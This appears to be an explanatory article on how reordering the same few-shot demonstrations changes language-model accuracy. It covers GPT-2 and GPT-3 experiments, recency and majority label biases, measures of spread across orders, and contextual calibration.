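# How the order of few-shot examples changes language model accuracy

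## What is a few-shot prompt, and what changes when only the order changes?

A few-shot prompt is text that contains several solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one. A language model is a neural network that, given some text, computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If the text contains a few answered questions and ends with a new question, a likely continuation is an answer to the new question. The model can therefore attempt a task it was not specifically trained for. Researchers call this in-context learning.

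*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) defined the few-shot setting as one where the model receives a few demonstrations when it is used, but its weights, the numbers set by earlier training, do not change. A demonstration is an input together with its answer. A prompt with a single demonstration is "one-shot", and a prompt with only an instruction is "zero-shot". Fine-tuning, the usual alternative, changes the weights and typically needs thousands of labelled examples or more.

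Text is a sequence, so the demonstrations must appear in some order. In 2021, two research groups found that changing only this order can move accuracy from near random guessing to near the level of trained classifiers.

### One prompt in two orders

One of those groups, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, showed how to build a prompt from two snippets of film reviews. The first snippet, "the greatest musicians", has the label 1 for positive. The second, "redundant concept", has the label 0 for negative. A template, which is a fixed wording with gaps, turns each pair into a line of text and replaces the number with a label word, "positive" or "negative". The lines then go one after another, and the review to classify goes last, with its sentiment left blank. If that test review is "nice movie", one order gives this prompt:

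```
Review: the greatest musicians. Sentiment: positive
Review: redundant concept. Sentiment: negative
Review: nice movie. Sentiment:
```

The other order gives this one:

```
Review: redundant concept. Sentiment: negative
Review: the greatest musicians. Sentiment: positive
Review: nice movie. Sentiment:
```

The experimenter compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two label words as the next token, and takes the more probable word as the prediction. Suppose that after the first prompt "positive" gets 0.12 and "negative" gets 0.08, with the remaining 0.80 spread over all other tokens. Rescaled to add up to one, the two probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, so the prediction is "positive". If the probabilities after the second prompt are 0.09 and 0.11, they rescale to 0.45 and 0.55, and the prediction changes to "negative". These numbers are invented, but real experiments use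 the same calculation. Accuracy is the share of test reviews for which the prediction matches the true label.

The model scores words, not abstract categories, so the choice of label word is part of the prompt's design. In two-way tasks, Brown and colleagues gave the options meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. For most tasks with longer answer options, they compared the likelihood per token so that an option's length did not count against it.

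*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) divides a prompt into three parts: the format, the set of examples, and the permutation, or order, of those examples. An experiment on order holds the first two fixed. The two prompts above contain the same words and labels, with the same test review last, and differ only in their permutation.

### Counting the orders

A set of n demonstrations has n! orders (n factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). Two demonstrations have 2 orders, four have 24, and eight have 40,320. Trying every order is feasible for four demonstrations but soon becomes impractical as more are added. Lu and colleagues scored each prompt on 256 test inputs, so testing 24 orders requires 6,144 predictions. Testing all the orders of eight demonstrations would require more than ten million. Experiments with larger sets therefore test a random sample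 of orders.

Many orders look alike if one pays attention only to the labels. The label pattern of an order is the sequence of its labels, with P for positive and N for negative. A balanced prompt of four, with two positive and two negative demonstrations, has six patterns:

PPNN, PNPN, PNNP, NPPN, NPNP, NNPP.

Each pattern covers four of the 24 orders, because the two positive demonstrations can be swapped without changing the pattern, and so can the two negative ones. If accuracy depended only on the label pattern, all four orders would score the same, so a difference between their scores would show that it also matters which review is in which position.

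The obvious way to find the best of 24 orders is to compare them on a development set, a set of labelled examples held out for choosing between prompts and kept separate from the test set used for the final score. Brown and colleagues used one to choose the number of demonstrations. But few-shot prompts are appealing because they need only a handful of labels, and a user who adds a development set of 250 reviews to the four in the prompt needs 254. Lu and colleagues objected to development sets because the extra annotation departs from a true few-shot setting.

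### Why order can matter at all

Most of machine learning treats labelled examples as a set, which has no order. For example, *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) used a simple text classifier as a comparison. This kind of classifier counts how often each of 50,000 common words occurs in a text and feeds the counts to a logistic regression, a formula that gives every word a weight for every class. Training looks for the weights that minimise the total error over all the examples. The total is the same in any order, so the best weights do not depend on the order of the data. In practice, many training procedures go through the examples a few at a time, so the order can slightly affect the result. Zhao and colleagues describe the order of training examples as typically an afterthought.

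This property is called permutation invariance, meaning that the prediction stays the same however the examples are rearranged. *DeepOSets* (2024), a mathematical treatment of in-context learning, describes in-context learning as a case of "set learning" for this reason. The examples are pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and their order carries no information about the rule that connects them. The same is true of film reviews in random order, so a perfect reader would give the same answer to both prompts above.

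A left-to-right language model has no such guarantee, and the reason lies in how it processes text. GPT-style models are transformers, networks that hold a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and update these vectors layer by layer. The central operation, attention, adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of information from other tokens. In a left-to-right model, also called a causal model, a mask limits which tokens can contribute. Before the model turns its attention scores for token i into weights, it adds to the score of each token j

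- 0, if j ≤ i
- −∞, if j > i.

Softmax, the function that converts scores into weights, takes the exponential of each score. The exponential of −∞ is zero, so every later token has a weight of exactly zero.

In the first film prompt, the vectors for "the greatest musicians" contain nothing about "redundant concept", while the vectors for "redundant concept" can incorporate the earlier review and its label. The second prompt reverses this dependence. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) describe the same effect for ten demonstrations in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*. The model encodes the first demonstration with no information from the other nine and the last with information from all of them, so a demonstration's encoding depends on its position.

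The test review comes last, so it can draw on every demonstration in either order, as *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) notes of causal models. The order can still affect the answer because the demonstrations' vectors differ between the two prompts, and later tokens can read earlier states but cannot change them, as Ok and Lee (2026) explain in *Lost in the Prompt Order*. They studied where a reading passage is placed in multiple-choice questions, not the order of demonstrations, but the constraint comes from the mask and applies to any prompt.

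Order also affects the model through positional encodings, signals that mark where each token stands. Without these or a mask, attention is a weighted sum that ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same sentence. Positional encodings can influence how much weight one token gives to another. The positive review is two lines above the blank in the first film prompt but only one line above it in the second. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) argues that positional encodings break permutation invariance. Position can therefore still make a difference in what Xiang and colleagues call prefix language models, which let all the demonstrations attend to one another.

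Order dependence comes from these architectures, not from in-context learning itself. *In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction* (2023), for example, presents a chemistry model that takes labelled molecules as context, with a proof that their order cannot affect its prediction. The architecture of a left-to-right language model allows order to matter, but two different sets of vectors might still lead to nearly the same probabilities for "positive" and "negative". Only measurement can show how often the probabilities differ by more than that.

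### The models and the tasks

The experiments in the two 2021 papers used GPT-2 and GPT-3, both from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) trained to predict the next word from all the previous ones. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with nearly the same design, but its largest version has 175 billion parameters. Both models also come in smaller sizes, so researchers can compare the effect of order across model sizes.

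Seven tasks come up repeatedly in this research. The percentage after each of the first six is its chance accuracy, which is the accuracy of picking labels at random (50% for two labels, 25% for four).

- SST-2: sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, in the two-way version that *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language-understanding tasks, uses (50%).
- Subj: subjective or objective sentences. Pang and Lee (2004), in *A Sentimental Education*, took 5,000 snippets from film reviews for the first class and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries for the second (50%).
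- AG News: news items on world affairs, sports, business or technology, from the collection that Zhang and colleagues assembled (25%).
- TREC: questions to sort by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a person or a location, with six kinds in all (17%).
- DBPedia: titles and abstracts of Wikipedia articles in 14 classes, such as company, athlete and album, also from Zhang and colleagues (7%).
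- CB: a short passage and a statement, where the model has to decide whether the statement is true, false or neither, given the passage (33%).
- GSM8K: 8,500 grade-school maths word problems from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The model writes out an answer instead of choosing a label, so guessing scores close to zero.

Random guessing is too low a baseline when some labels are much more common than others. On CB, always giving the most frequent label was right for 51.8% of the test inputs that Lu and colleagues used, compared with 33% for random guessing. A model that scores 50% on CB may therefore have learned nothing from its prompt. On SST-2 and Subj, the two labels are about equally common, so the two baselines are nearly equal.

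### Measuring the spread

Order spread is how much accuracy varies across orders of the same demonstrations. Two common measures are the range and the standard deviation. The range is the best accuracy minus the worst. The standard deviation is the typical distance of an order's accuracy from the mean, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference.

The range and the standard deviation can give quite different impressions of how much order matters. If 23 of 24 orders score 80% and one scores 50%, the range is 30 points and the standard deviation is 6. If 12 orders score 80% and 12 score 50%, the range is still 30 points, but the standard deviation is 15. The range shows how bad an unlucky choice could be, while the standard deviation better reflects how much a typical choice matters. Adding more orders to a sample can widen the range but never narrow it, so ranges over 10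 orders and over 100 orders are not directly comparable.

A standard deviation also needs a statement of what varied. Many published figures come from experiments that drew new demonstrations as well as new orders, or that averaged over orders first and then measured the variation between sets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, separate the two sources. They take M different sets of demonstrations and try P orders of each. If a(i, j) is the accuracy with set i in order j, their order sensitivity is

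(1/M) × [ std(a(1,1), …, a(1,P)) + … + std(a(M,1), …, a(M,P)) ].

Each standard deviation (std) is computed within a single set of demonstrations, so differences between sets don't affect it. Averaging over sets keeps one unusual set from determining the result. In their main comparison, M and P are both 10, giving 100 prompts for each model and task. To measure the effect of changing the demonstrations instead, they hold the permutation fixed and take the standard deviation across sets. This requires a default order for each set, because "the same order" has no obvious meaning when the sets contain different reviews. For classification tasks, they sort the demonstrations alphabetically by label, then alphabetically within each label, and apply each permutation to that order.

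## How far can reordering the same examples move accuracy?

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the same four labelled film reviews in a prompt could take the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 54.3%, barely above guessing, to 93.4%. They drew ten random sets of four reviews from SST-2, kept the prompt's format fixed, and tested all 24 orders of each set. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, a classifier fine-tuned on the full training set of more than 60,000 examples scored 95.0%, less than two points above GPT-3's result with the best order. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the order of the reviews can matter as much as the choice of reviews, or more.

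They also printed an example with only two reviews. Shortened, one order is:

```
Review: the whole thing's fairly lame [...] Answer: Negative
Review: this quiet, introspective [...] Answer: Positive
```

With this prompt, the same GPT-3 model classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly. The reverse order is:

```
Review: this quiet, introspective [...] Answer: Positive
Review: the whole thing's fairly lame [...] Answer: Negative
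```

The model's accuracy was 51.3% with the second prompt. Someone who tried only this prompt would conclude that the model cannot classify sentiment.

The swap moves each review to a new position and changes the label pattern from NP to PN, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reviews from that of the labels (the next section covers the model's pull towards the last label). Zhao and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the problem, so it shows how bad an unlucky order can be, but not how often such orders occur.

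The standard deviations in their main results combine the effect of changing the examples with the effect of changing their order, because the researchers drew five sets of examples per task and put each set in one arbitrary order. With four SST-2 examples, the 2.7B model averaged 59.1% accuracy with a standard deviation of 10.2 points.

### Six model sizes and eleven tasks

Lu and colleagues, in a study posted in April 2021 and published at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in May 2022, tested order much more broadly. They used four sizes of GPT-2, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of GPT-3, with 2.7 and 175 billion. The eleven tasks were all text classification, ranging from sentiment to textual entailment (whether one statement follows from another). They tested each prompt on only 256 items to limit the cost of OpenAI's paid service.

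For most models, the experiments used five random sets of demonstrations in 24 orders each, or 120 prompts per task. The largest GPT-3 was expensive to run, so it was tested on only two sets in 12 orders each, or 24 prompts per task. Each set had four demonstrations, except for AG News and DBPedia, whose longer texts made it hard to fit four within GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens.

On SST-2, some orders of a single balanced set of examples scored above 85% while others stayed near 50%. The 1.5B version of GPT-2 passed 90% with its best order. Lu and colleagues compare this spread with fine-tuning, where different random starting weights typically give a standard deviation below one point.

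The table shows six of their results, in percent. The last column is the average for the four best orders of each set, which they picked using the evaluation labels. They call this the oracle because a user without those labels could not make the same choice.

| Task | Model | Mean accuracy | Reported standard deviation | Mean of the best four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0 | 13.2 | 85.5 |
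| SST-2 | GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5 | 10.3 | 88.9 |
| SST-2 | GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0 | 10.7 | 89.8 |
| SST-2 | GPT-3 175B | 93.9 | 0.6 | 94.7 |
| Subj | GPT-3 2.7B | 49.1 | 2.9 | 60.3 |
| Subj | GPT-3 175B | 71.2 | 7.3 | 81.1 |

It is not entirely clear what these standard deviations cover. Lu and colleagues describe them in the text as taken over the five sets, but in the table's caption they describe the results as coming from five random draws over 24 orders. A standard deviation over all 120 scores, which would again mix sets with orders, is the most natural reading but does not fit every row. For the 2.7B model on Subj, the best four of 24 orders average 11.2 points above the mean. If a sixth of all scores average that far above the mean, the standard deviation over all the scores must be at least 5.0, but the table lists 2.9. The column is therefore a rough guide to spread, not a measure of the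 within-set order sensitivity that Li and colleagues define.

The gap between the average accuracy of all orders and that of the best four isolates the effect of order better, because every set contributes equally to both averages and differences between sets cancel out. For the 0.3B model on SST-2, the gap is 24.5 points. Part of any such gap is luck, because picking the highest scores favors orders that happened to suit these 256 items.

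### Ceilings and floors

A larger model doesn't always reduce the spread. On SST-2 the spread falls from 10.7 to 0.6, but on Subj it rises from 2.9 for the 2.7B model to 7.3 for the 175B model. This is because the spread depends heavily on how close the average accuracy is to the top or bottom of the scale.

Suppose that no order scores below 50% or above 95% on SST-2. If the mean over orders is m, the standard deviation cannot be larger than

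√((m − 50) × (95 − m)).

This limit is 7.0 points at a mean of 93.9 and 19.3 at a mean of 61.0, and it peaks at 22.5 halfway between the two bounds. A model that averages 93.9% can't have many bad orders, because even a few would pull the average down. The 175B model really was insensitive to order on SST-2, at least for the 24 prompts that Lu and colleagues ran, but that result covers only one model on one easy task. On Subj, the same model averaged 71.2%, and its best four orders scored almost ten points higher.

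A small spread does not indicate robustness when accuracy is near chance. The 2.7B model averaged 49.1% on Subj, no better than guessing, and most of its orders gave similar accuracy because they all failed. The smallest GPT-2 is a clearer example. It averaged 52.1% on Subj with a standard deviation of 0.7, the lowest of the six models, so it would count as the most robust model in the study if judged by spread alone.

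The spread across orders is therefore hard to interpret without the mean. The mean can also obscure differences between example sets. For the 2.7B model on Subj, the best four orders average 60.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 across sets, so some sets probably had orders that worked well while others had none.

### How much of the range could be chance?

Even if all 24 orders were equally good, they would not score exactly the same on a finite test. If an order's true accuracy is p and the test has n items, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

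√(p(1 − p) / n).

If true accuracy is 50% and the test set has 256 examples, the standard error of measured accuracy is 0.5/16, or 3.1 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 24 independent draws from a normal distribution are on average about 3.9 standard deviations apart. So 24 equally good orders with independent errors would show a range of about 12 points, which a reader could mistake for an effect of order.

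The 39-point range on SST-2 is far larger than chance would produce. *few shot learning*, the public code for Zhao and colleagues' study, uses 300 test items per prompt to replicate the GPT-2 results. If the GPT-3 runs used the same number, chance would produce a range of about 11 points over 24 orders and about 16 points over all 240. The 37-point difference between the two-review prompts is roughly 11 times its standard error, so it is also too large to be due to chance.

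The noise is usually smaller than this calculation suggests, because every order is tested on the same items. If a sample happens to contain many difficult reviews, all the orders score lower together, and the differences between them barely change. The noise in a comparison depends on how often one order gets an item right and the other gets it wrong. For two equally good orders that disagree in this way on a share d of n items, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). If their errors are independent and each order is 50% accurate, they disagree on half the items, and the standard error is 4.4 points. If they disagree on only a tenth, it is 2.0 points, and the expected range over 24 such orders falls from 12 points to between 5 and 6.

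Chance can also produce gaps in the best-four column. If all 24 orders were equally good and their errors independent, the best four would still average about 4.5 points above the mean at 50% accuracy. The 2.7B model's gap on Subj is 11.2 points, well above that, so order mattered even there. For the 175B model on SST-2, the standard error is 1.5 points, and the best four of 12 equally good orders would average about 1.5 points above the mean by chance. The actual gap is 0.8 points, so there is no reason to think that any of those orders was better than another.

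### More examples, other templates and other sets

Lu and colleagues tested whether adding demonstrations makes the GPT-2 models less sensitive to order, using a random sample of at most 24 orders for each number of demonstrations. Average accuracy rose, but the spread between orders stayed high and sometimes grew. They concluded that order sensitivity is probably a fundamental issue of in-context learning, however many examples the prompt contains. That is a broad conclusion to draw from GPT-2, and later experiments with newer models and far longer prompts test it more directly.

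Zhao and colleagues also found high variance with up to 16 examples, on three tasks. They varied the example sets in these runs, so the variance can't be attributed to order alone. A smaller spread can also mean that the prompts are uniformly bad. When the 2.7B model went from four to eight SST-2 examples, the standard deviation fell from 10.2 to 4.3 points, but the mean also fell, from 59.1% to 54.0%. The 175B model improved in both respects on AG News, with the mean rising from 61.0% to 79.1% and the standard deviation falling from 10.9 to 2.6 points. Each of these standard deviations comes from only five prompts, so they are imprecise.

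Changing the template does not remove the spread either. Lu and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiment on the four GPT-2 models with four templates. One replaced "positive" and "negative" with "good" and "bad", and another dropped the "Review" and "Sentiment" headings and ended each review with "It was" and the label. The standard deviation stayed between 6.4 and 13.2 points across all 16 combinations of model and template, but the average was less stable. The 1.5B model averaged 80.4% with one template and 54.5% with another, so a bad template can lower accuracy as much as a bad order. Zhao and colleagues tried 15 formats for SST-2, including ones that looked like conversations or web pages. Some were better on average, but accuracy still varied widely with the choice of examples in all ten formats they plotted.

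Both groups found this effect across several random sets of reviews, though some sets worked much better than others. With four examples, the 2.7B GPT-3 averaged 78.0% on SST-2 in Lu and colleagues' experiments and 59.1% in Zhao and colleagues' main results. The two groups used different reviews and slightly different templates, and Zhao and colleagues did not balance the labels in those runs.

Some sets of examples perform poorly even in their best order. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports a test of GPT-2 on 30 random sets of four examples, with each set in its best order and with contextual calibration applied. This correction, from Zhao and colleagues, rescales the label probabilities so that a meaningless input such as "N/A" gets equal scores for all labels. On TREC, nine of the 30 sets still scored below the average for random examples without calibration.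 For those sets, replacing the examples would help more than reordering them.

### Does order matter when every question gets its own examples?

One early study reached the opposite conclusion. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, gave GPT-3 a different set of demonstrations for every test question. They used a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, and retrieved the training questions whose vectors were closest to that of the test question. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, they retrieved 64 examples per question and tried five orders:

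- three random orders, which scored 42.0%, 42.5% and 42.0%
- the most similar example first, which scored 41.6%
- the most similar example last, which scored 42.8%.

Accuracy varied by 1.2 points across the five orders. The test has about 3,600 questions, so each score has a standard error of 0.8 points. If the orders were equally good and their errors independent, chance alone would produce an expected range of about 1.9 points. Retrieving similar examples instead of random ones raised accuracy from 28.6% to 41.6%. Liu and colleagues concluded that order has no significant impact on their method. On two other sets of factual questions, placing the most similar example first did slightly better than placing it last, so no order was consistently best.

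Li, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Demonstration Retriever for In-Context Learning*, also found that order made little difference when a retriever they had trained chose the examples. The retriever learned to prefer an example if, shown on its own, it made a language model more likely to give the correct answer. Across ten random orders, GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, scored between 92.0% and 92.5% on SST-2 and between 96.2% and 96.6% on TREC. On two text-generation tasks, the best and worst orders also differed by less than one point. With randomly chosen examples, the same model scored 57.7% on SST-2.

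Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion was the opposite of Liu and colleagues'. They pointed to a difference in setting, since retrieval needs a large labelled training set to search, and a user with only four labelled reviews doesn't have one. The two groups therefore studied different situations, but this doesn't explain why order should matter less in one of them.

One likely reason is that the effects of order average out when demonstrations are retrieved for each question. The last example and its answer vary between questions, so any bias they cause helps on some questions and hurts on others. With fixed demonstrations, every test review follows the same text. An order that biases the model towards "negative" therefore affects all the reviews, and accuracy on a balanced test falls towards 50%.

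Shuffling the examples separately for each question can hide the effect of order on overall accuracy. If a test has 1,000 questions, each with its own examples, and 70% of the possible orders lead to the right answer for each question, the number of right answers will average 700 across shuffles, with a standard deviation of 14 or 15. Almost every shuffle of the whole test would score close to 70%, even though the order determines whether the model answers each question correctly.

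Xiang and colleagues measured how reordering affects individual answers. They drew ten random demonstrations for each test item and asked the model the same question with the demonstrations in 20 different orders. Among the items the model answered correctly in most orders, they calculated the share it got wrong in at least one. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, that share was 58.4% on SST-5, a five-label version of the film-review task, and 19.5% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Giving each item its own examples therefore does not make the answers stable. The examples were random, so the shares might be lower with examples retrieved to match each item.

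The quality of the examples also seems to matter. The clearest evidence comes from *Finding Support Examples for In-Context Learning* (2023), which, like Lu and colleagues' experiments, uses the same demonstrations for the whole task. The paper describes a search through a labelled training set for a few examples that represent the task well. On four tasks, it compares four sets found this way with four random sets, testing each set in eight random orders on the large version of GPT-2 (0.8B). With random examples, the worst orders scored no better than guessing. With the selected examples, most orders scored about the same, though a few still did no better than guessing. The search may have favoured sets that tolerate reordering, because it tried different orders on a validation set and kept the ones that scored best.

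*What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared fixed and retrieved examples by giving OpenAI's Codex model four examples in three different orders. In one bug-fixing task, fixed random examples produced exactly the right fix 7.3% of the time, and the relative spread across orders (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 16%. Retrieving examples with BM-25, a standard keyword search method, raised accuracy to 21.9% and cut the relative spread to 1.8%. Much of that reduction comes from dividing by a larger mean, but the standard deviation also fell, from about 1.2 points to 0.4. When Codex wrote programs from descriptions, however, two of the four retrieval methods had a larger relative spread on exact matches than fixed random examples did. Three orders are too few to estimate any of these spreads precisely.

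Li, Lv and colleagues' results are stable partly because scores of 92% and 96% leave little room for variation. Their retriever also probably tends to find examples with the same label as the test review, because those are the most likely to raise the probability of the correct label. If all eight examples are positive, reordering them doesn't change the sequence of labels. Neither explanation fits Natural Questions, where accuracy was about 42% and the answers were free text. A more likely explanation there is that gains on some questions offset losses on others when the results are averaged. The five total scores don't show how many individual answers changed from one order to the next.

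## Why does the last example's label pull the prediction?

Language models tend to repeat labels from the prompt, and in several models the labels near the end have the strongest effect. Zhao and colleagues called this stronger effect of later labels recency bias. Reordering the examples changes which label comes last, so recency bias offers a direct explanation of why order affects accuracy.

To measure the effect of the last example's label, researchers gave the 2.7B version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and varied the order and mix of the labels. For each pattern, they counted how often the model predicted Positive on a validation set in which half the reviews were positive. When two positive examples were followed by two negative ones (PPNN), the model heavily favoured Negative. Each label appears twice in that prompt, so label frequency can't explain the preference.

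How often a label appears in the prompt has a separate effect, which Zhao and colleagues call majority label bias. The model strongly favored the label that most of the examples shared. A prompt with one example is the simplest case, because it contains only one label to repeat. Adding a single example lowered the 2.7B model's accuracy on DBPedia from 36.0% to 25.9%.

In the pattern PPPN, the two biases favor opposite labels. The last example outweighed the three positive ones before it, and the model predicted Negative for nearly 90% of the reviews. (The paper's text prints the pattern as "P P N", but it also says three quarters of the examples are positive, which fits PPPN but not PPN.)

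The same pull appears when the answer can be any word. LAMA is a test of factual knowledge in which the model completes sentences such as "Obama was born in". With four solved examples, the 2.7B model repeated an answer from the prompt 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was in the prompt only 24.7% of the time. The next table gives these percentages by the position of the repeated answer.

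| Position of the example | Model gives its answer | Its answer is correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.7 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| Second | 19.8 | 11.5 | 8.3 |
| Third | 29.9 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Fourth | 26.8 | 10.7 | 16.1 |

The model over-predicted the answers from all four positions, which shows a general tendency to copy. The over-prediction rose from about 8 points for the first two positions to 14 and 16 for the last two, which is the recency effect. The model gave the third answer most often, but that answer was also correct most often. The first two columns add up to more than the overall rates, probably because some prompts contained the same answer more than once.

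### The biases as a weighted vote

A simple formula makes it easier to see how the biases combine. Let the log-odds of Positive be the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of Negative, so that the model predicts Positive when the log-odds are above zero. Suppose that they are the sum of two parts: the evidence in the test review, and a lean that is the same for every review. For four examples, the lean is

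b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄,

where sᵢ is +1 if example i is positive and −1 if it is negative, wᵢ is the weight of position i, and b is a preference that the model has whatever the examples are.

Weights that grow towards the end of the prompt produce both majority label bias and recency bias, while equal weights would produce only majority label bias. For the prediction after PPPN to lean towards Negative, w₄ must be larger than b + w₁ + w₂ + w₃. Zhao and colleagues did not fit such a formula, and real models need not follow it exactly.

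The constant b stands for a third bias in their account, common token bias, which is a preference for words that are frequent in the model's training data. On DBPedia, whose 14 classes are equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The frequency of a label word on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted it. This bias affects which order works best, even though reordering the examples cannot change b.

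With two reviews in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 88.5% when the negative review came first (NP) and 51.3% when it came second (PN). Recency bias alone would push predictions equally far in opposite directions, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap. The gap could arise if GPT-3 also had a fixed preference for "Negative", which the last label would offset in the order NP and strengthen in the order PN. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues give only the accuracies for these two prompts, but it illustrates how the best label pattern can depend on a model's other preferences. Lu and colleagues did find that the ranking of label patterns differs from model to model.

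### How a lean produces chance accuracy

A model can favor one label so strongly that it scores no better than guessing, even if it ranks every positive review above every negative one. Suppose it gives Positive a probability of 0.90 and 0.80 for two positive test reviews, and 0.65 and 0.55 for two negative ones. All four probabilities are above 0.5, so the model predicts Positive every time and is right half the time. With a threshold of 0.7, it would get all four right.

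Zhao and colleagues found a real prompt that behaved much like this. The model gave most SST-2 reviews a high probability of being positive, including many negative ones. When they raised the threshold for predicting positive from 0.5 to 0.68, accuracy on the validation set was 94%, so the model's scores contained enough information to separate most positive reviews from negative ones. But they needed the true labels to find that threshold, and a user without labels may not reach the same accuracy.

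The share of predictions that go to each label limits how accurate a model can be. If a test has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and the model predicts Positive for a share q of them, its accuracy cannot exceed

1 − |q − 0.5|.

If a model predicts Negative for 90 of 100 reviews but only 50 are negative, at least 40 predictions must be wrong, so its accuracy is at most 60%. This is roughly the limit for the PPPN prompt, however well the model distinguishes positive from negative reviews. Conversely, with an order that scores 93.4% on a balanced test, the model must predict Positive between 43.4% and 56.6% of the time.

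Accuracy can fall to 50% because the model favors one label or because it guesses at random. Lu and colleagues found that with most of the failing orders on SST-2, the model predicted one label far too often. Their GlobalE method for choosing an order builds on this observation.

*Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) gives more direct evidence that the threshold is often the problem. It compares four prompts on the 0.8B GPT-2 and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Moving the threshold alone could lower accuracy from near state of the art to random guessing. Every prompt performed well with a suitable threshold, but the best threshold varied between prompts and between models. For these prompts, much of the loss in accuracy came from using a fixed threshold of 0.5.

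### Contextual calibration

A user with only four labelled reviews cannot search for the best threshold. Zhao and colleagues proposed estimating the model's lean by keeping the examples and replacing the test review with "N/A", which has no content to classify. A model with no lean would give each label a probability of 0.5. When the prompt had one negative review followed by one positive review, GPT-3 gave Positive 0.618 and Negative 0.382.

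Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability that the label received for the content-free input, and then picks the label with the larger result. For a review that scores 0.55 for Positive, the calculation is

- Positive: 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89
- Negative: 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18.

The prediction changes from Positive to Negative. The review scored above 0.5 but lower than "N/A", which suggests that its content made Positive less likely.

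With two labels, this is the same as moving the threshold. Let p be a review's score for Positive and t the score of the content-free input. The calibrated prediction is Positive if

p / t > (1 − p) / (1 − t).

Multiplying both sides by t(1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), which simplifies to p > t, so the new threshold in the example is 0.618. Calibration subtracts the log-odds of "N/A", 0.48 here, from the log-odds of every review. If "N/A" contains no evidence, its log-odds equal the lean. With more than two labels, each label has its own divisor.

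The model's lean toward a label depends on the examples and their order, so every order needs its own correction. Each correction takes one extra query per content-free input. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three such inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a masked word.

The method often raised accuracy a great deal. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3 with four examples. Cells show the mean accuracy in percent over five sets of examples, with the standard deviation in brackets.

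| Task | Model | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.7B | 59.1 (10.2) | 79.9 (7.8) |
| SST-2 | 175B | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
| AG News | 2.7B | 43.3 (8.3) | 71.1 (8.5) |
| AG News | 175B | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| TREC | 2.7B | 25.8 (11.5) | 38.6 (13.2) |
| CB | 175B | 45.2 (19.4) | 60.7 (6.7) |

These standard deviations combine differences between example sets with differences between orders, so they do not measure how calibration affects order sensitivity. The sets also had unequal numbers of each label, so calibration was correcting majority label bias as well as recency bias.

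Calibration raised the 175B model's accuracy on DBPedia from 22.0% to 59.7% even when the prompt contained no examples. There was no last label to repeat, so this gain must have come from correcting the model's preferences among the label words themselves.

On AG News, Zhao and colleagues compared contextual calibration with the best rescaling they could find using the validation set's labels. For the 175B model, contextual calibration came close to this upper bound without any labels.

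### What calibration leaves behind

With two labels, calibration moves the threshold without changing the ranking of the reviews. If order sensitivity came entirely from a constant bias toward one label, and "N/A" measured that bias accurately, all orders should score about the same after calibration.

Calibration does not fully remove the effect of example order. Lu and colleagues calibrated the 1.5B GPT-2 on SST-2 with two examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, but the variance between orders remained high. This was a narrow test, because two examples have only two possible orders. *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) reports a test of all 24 orders of four fixed examples on Meta's LLaMA models. Calibration made accuracy more stable, but the models were still sensitive to order.

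One possible reason is that the content-free input gives a poor estimate of the lean. The choice of input affects accuracy. With one SST-2 example in the prompt, Zhao and colleagues measured 66.5% accuracy without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man."

A bad estimate can also make a good prompt worse. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* reports results for the 0.3B GPT-2 with four examples, again averaged over five sets. Calibration raised accuracy on AG News, SST-2 and TREC, but on Amazon product reviews it lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 76.3% and increased the standard deviation from 3.7 to 14.0 points. A threshold of 0.5 already worked well for those reviews, and calibration replaced it with a worse one. Results were better for Ada and Babbage, two of the smaller GPT-3 models, where calibration reduced the standard deviation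 in seven of eight comparisons.

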